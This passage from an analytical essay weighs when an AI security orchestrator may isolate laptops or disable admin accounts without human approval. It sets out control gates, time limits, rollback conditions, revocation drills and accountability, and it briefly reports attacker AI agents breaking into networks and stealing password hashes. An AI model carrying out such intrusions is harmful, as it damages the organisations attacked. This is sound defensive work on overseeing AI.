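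The analysts who judge the incidents could be wrong, particularly if they have seen the orchestrator's verdict. The company counts every disputed case as wrongful and has a second person, who hasn't seen the verdict, recheck a random sample.

A listed laptop may be doing work nobody knew about, such as running a payroll job at 04:00. The company therefore removes any laptop that other machines regularly contact from the list. It will probably miss a few, and for those the 60-minute limit has to keep the damage small.

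Another defeater is that the handover to an analyst may fail. If nobody answers the page, an infected laptop comes back online after an hour, and an intruder who noticed the interruption may move faster. The gate can page a second analyst after 20 minutes and a manager after 40. If none of the three answers, the company is in roughly the position it would have been in without the orchestrator, but an hour later.

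Only part of the last defeater has an answer. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that attackers can use one stolen identity to get into cloud services, often without malware and without moving to another machine. If the thief in the 03:00 example signs in from their own computer, isolating the employee's laptop does not stop them. The top claim therefore requires a suspicious program on the laptop. Ending the account's sessions is a different action and needs its own case.

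### The same argument for a domain administrator

A domain administrator's account can change almost every computer and account on a company's Windows network. Suppose that disabling such an account by mistake costs $100,000 and disabling it in time prevents $2 million of damage. The threshold is then about 5%, so under the formula, fairly weak evidence would be enough to act on. The other steps are harder to support.

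The error rate is the first part of the case that has to be dropped, because if the company sees two such cases a year, 149 trials without an error would take about 75 years. Staging more cases would be faster, but the testers would then choose the mix of cases.

The time limit doesn't work either. Reconnecting an isolated laptop too early puts one infected machine back online, but a thief who regains access to a stolen administrator account can create a second account within a minute. Without the time limit, a wrongful lockout lasts until another administrator reverses it. Automatic jobs that run under the account may also fail, and someone may have to restart them by hand.

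The gate can still prevent a total lockout by ensuring that two administrators can sign in. But a cap on the number of actions gives little protection when a single action does the harm. An extortionist might need to lock out only the administrator on duty before starting the real attack. A thief with administrator rights might also alter the logs or switch off the EDR, making the orchestrator's evidence unreliable.

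Two of the sub-claims still hold. An analyst can take over this case as quickly as any other, and acting quickly brings a greater benefit than it does for a laptop. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, the agent had copied five password hashes from the domain controller, the server that manages the network's accounts.

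The company could let the orchestrator prepare the command and page two people who can approve it within five minutes. The company can also make the account less useful to a thief. In its yearly security review, Microsoft describes the core failure as "too much standing access, too loosely enforced" and recommends tiered administration (Coker, *Microsoft*, 2026), in which administrators use their powerful accounts only on designated machines, so malware on an ordinary laptop can't steal an administrator's session.

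### Conditions for promotion and withdrawal

For laptop isolation, the company could write these conditions into the case before testing starts:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| From shadow mode to approval | 93 incidents with at most one wrongful order; the gate and the timer have passed their tests |
| From approval to acting alone on 500 laptops | 313 further incidents with at most two wrongful proposals, including any that analysts rejected; 59 successful drills |
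| From 500 laptops to all 4,600 | 30 days without an overrun or an unexplained side effect |
| Back to approval | Five wrongful isolations in a month or three in a day; more than 1 late handover in 20 in a month; six months without a renewal of the case |
| Full stop | One isolation of an unlisted machine, one that lasts more than 60 minutes, or one command that bypassed the gate |

The 93 incidents support an error rate below 1 in 20, which seems low enough while an analyst checks every order. At four incidents a day, reaching the whole list takes a little over four months.

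A single failure of the gate or the timer is enough for a full stop because both are ordinary programs, and a fault in them will recur until someone corrects it. A language model will make occasional mistakes even when nothing has changed, so its limits have to allow for chance. An orchestrator that is wrong once in 200 cases has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the limit of five wrongful isolations in a month of 120 cases. One that has deteriorated to 1 in 10 will reach it in more than 99% of months. The limit is slow to catch smaller declines, since an orchestrator wrong in 1 of 25 cases, twice the tolerated rate, would reach it in only about half of months.

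Some commands should always require a person's approval. Fatouros and colleagues send high-impact, low-confidence or irreversible actions to a person no matter how well the system has performed.

The company also has to be able to withdraw this authority quickly. Columbus suggests measuring "agent revocation time", how long a security team takes to shut down its own agents. This company could set a limit of five minutes and practise the shutdown every month.

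### Changes that require new tests

| Change | What it puts in doubt | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The choice of targets | 313 incidents in shadow mode, then 93 with approval |
| Standing instructions | The choice of targets | The same |
| Tool interface | The evidence, and whether commands work | Deliberate faults and 299 timed isolations, with approval in the meantime |
| Network, such as a new office | The list of laptops and the mix of cases | A new list, and approval for the affected laptops until they have their own record |
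| New attack method | The benefit, and resistance to deception | An attempt by testers to use the method within a week |

Model changes cause the most trouble because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the organisation that uses the model may not control when they happen. If a provider replaced the model twice a year without notice, and the orchestrator needed approval for the next 313 incidents each time, it would act alone for less than 60% of the year. If the provider kept the old version available, that version could keep isolating laptops while the new one built up its record in shadow mode. The company needs a contract that guarantees this overlap.

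Fatouros and colleagues similarly re-verify an extension when an upgrade adds new claims about it, and they require stricter human review for this than for routine events.

New attack methods are easy to overlook because nothing in the company has changed. CrowdStrike reports a fifteenfold jump in monthly attempts at device-code phishing, which tricks people into approving a login on the attacker's device. The victim's laptop may show nothing unusual, so cases collected before the jump would make isolating a laptop look more useful than it now is.

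### How fast intruders move

Withholding authority gives an intruder extra time, because the system must wait for approval before acting. Intruders' speed is usually measured by breakout time, the time they need to get from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* reports that the average had fallen from 84 minutes in 2022 to 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports that ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four among its customers. Both companies sell fast response, but their averages are similar.

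AI agents have made some attacks faster still. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. At that rate, an agent issues 125 commands during a five-minute approval. In July 2026, Amazon watched an agent complete an attack on one of its decoy systems in under 13 minutes. CrowdStrike now considers breakout time outdated because it no longer gives defenders a useful gap to measure, though its executives haven't agreed on a replacement.

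Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 22 seconds between an initial break-in and the handoff to a second criminal group, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This figure is less relevant here because the first group often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so a handoff doesn't mean that anyone has reached another machine. Handoffs occurred in only 9% of investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). In one case, about 70 minutes passed before the second group became active.

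Help Net Security also reports that intruders stayed in a network for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Saving 20 minutes after the alert makes little difference if the intruder has already been inside for two weeks. Still, the best argument for isolating laptops early is that stopping an attack at one machine is much easier than recovering after it has spread.

Waiting for approval may also be a small part of the delay. On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer organisation, using AI agents for most of the attack. Columbus reports that the institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding and nine more hours to contain it. An orchestrator with a command ready for one on-call person to approve could have saved most of that time.

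In the laptop case, granting authority can be justified even if withholding it costs fairly little. The 29 wrongful isolations a year cost about $1,460 in total, so acting at once would more than cover them if it saved $5,000 in a single incident every three years.

### Too slow or too soon

Some people in the industry think human approval is already too slow. A ReliaQuest executive told Infosecurity Magazine that AI agents contain attacks in four minutes on average, while response without automation takes 16 hours, which is too slow to beat attackers. This comparison omits a middle option, in which software investigates and a person approves the command. But an approver who is asleep or busy with other requests can easily take longer than the average attacker takes to break out.

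Government agencies are more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The British NCSC expects benefits mainly where tasks are repetitive, well understood and low-risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports that the NCSC also considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Four of the six agencies returned to the subject in August with NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), which supports using AI to detect and respond to attacks but still calls human oversight essential.

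Both sides could probably accept the laptop case. The action is repetitive, lasts an hour at most and can't affect machines outside the list. An analyst also reviews every isolation soon after it happens. A strict reading of the agencies' advice might still exclude it if the laptops hold sensitive data.

The disagreement matters more for the domain administrator's account, where a delay may be disastrous but the company has almost no evidence about the orchestrator's error rate. Data on attackers' speed support the sub-claim that acting early is worthwhile, but they don't show that the orchestrator would disable the right account. For now, the cautious side has the better argument on such accounts, provided that the company has somebody awake to approve the command.

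### Who signs and who pays

Adler and Klaes explain that the top claim depends on who makes it. A supplier makes claims about a component, a manufacturer about the system's intended use, and an operating company about its actual use. For an orchestrator, the division might look like this:

| Party | What it can see | What it can't see | What it could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its instructions, its test results and combined data from customers | The customer's network, and mistakes nobody reports | That the product behaves as described under stated conditions |
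| Operator | Its staff, network and incidents, and what each mistake cost | How the provider trained the model, and changes the provider doesn't announce | That the remaining risk is acceptable here |
| Independent assessor | Whatever the other two disclose, plus its own sample of incidents | Events nobody recorded, and anything after the assessment | That the evidence is genuine and supports the claims |

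Only the operator can sign the whole case. The vendor's existing certificates may help show that the EDR carries out commands correctly, but they don't cover this company's laptops or night shift. A named manager who answers for the losses should sign, preferably not the one who bought the product. The analyst on duty shouldn't sign, although Fatouros and colleagues note that a single analyst can trigger actions that bind the whole organisation. CISA lists gaps in accountability among the risks of AI agents, and a decision with no named owner would be such a gap.

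The operator also bears most of the loss from a wrongful action. The employee loses an hour of work, which the company pays for, and customers may lose a service if the target was an administrator's account. The contract largely determines how much the company can recover from the vendor. McAfee agreed to pay reasonable repair expenses after its faulty update in 2010, but repairs usually account for only part of the loss.

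A contract could make the vendor share the risk that its claim is wrong. Suppose the vendor promises that at most 1 in 50 isolations will be wrongful and agrees to pay $500 for each wrongful one above that rate. If the true rate were 1 in 10, it would owe about $58,000 a year. A vendor that trusts its figures gives up little by agreeing, so a refusal would give the buyer reason to doubt them. Because the two sides might dispute which isolations were wrongful, the contract should name an independent judge and require a log that neither side can edit.
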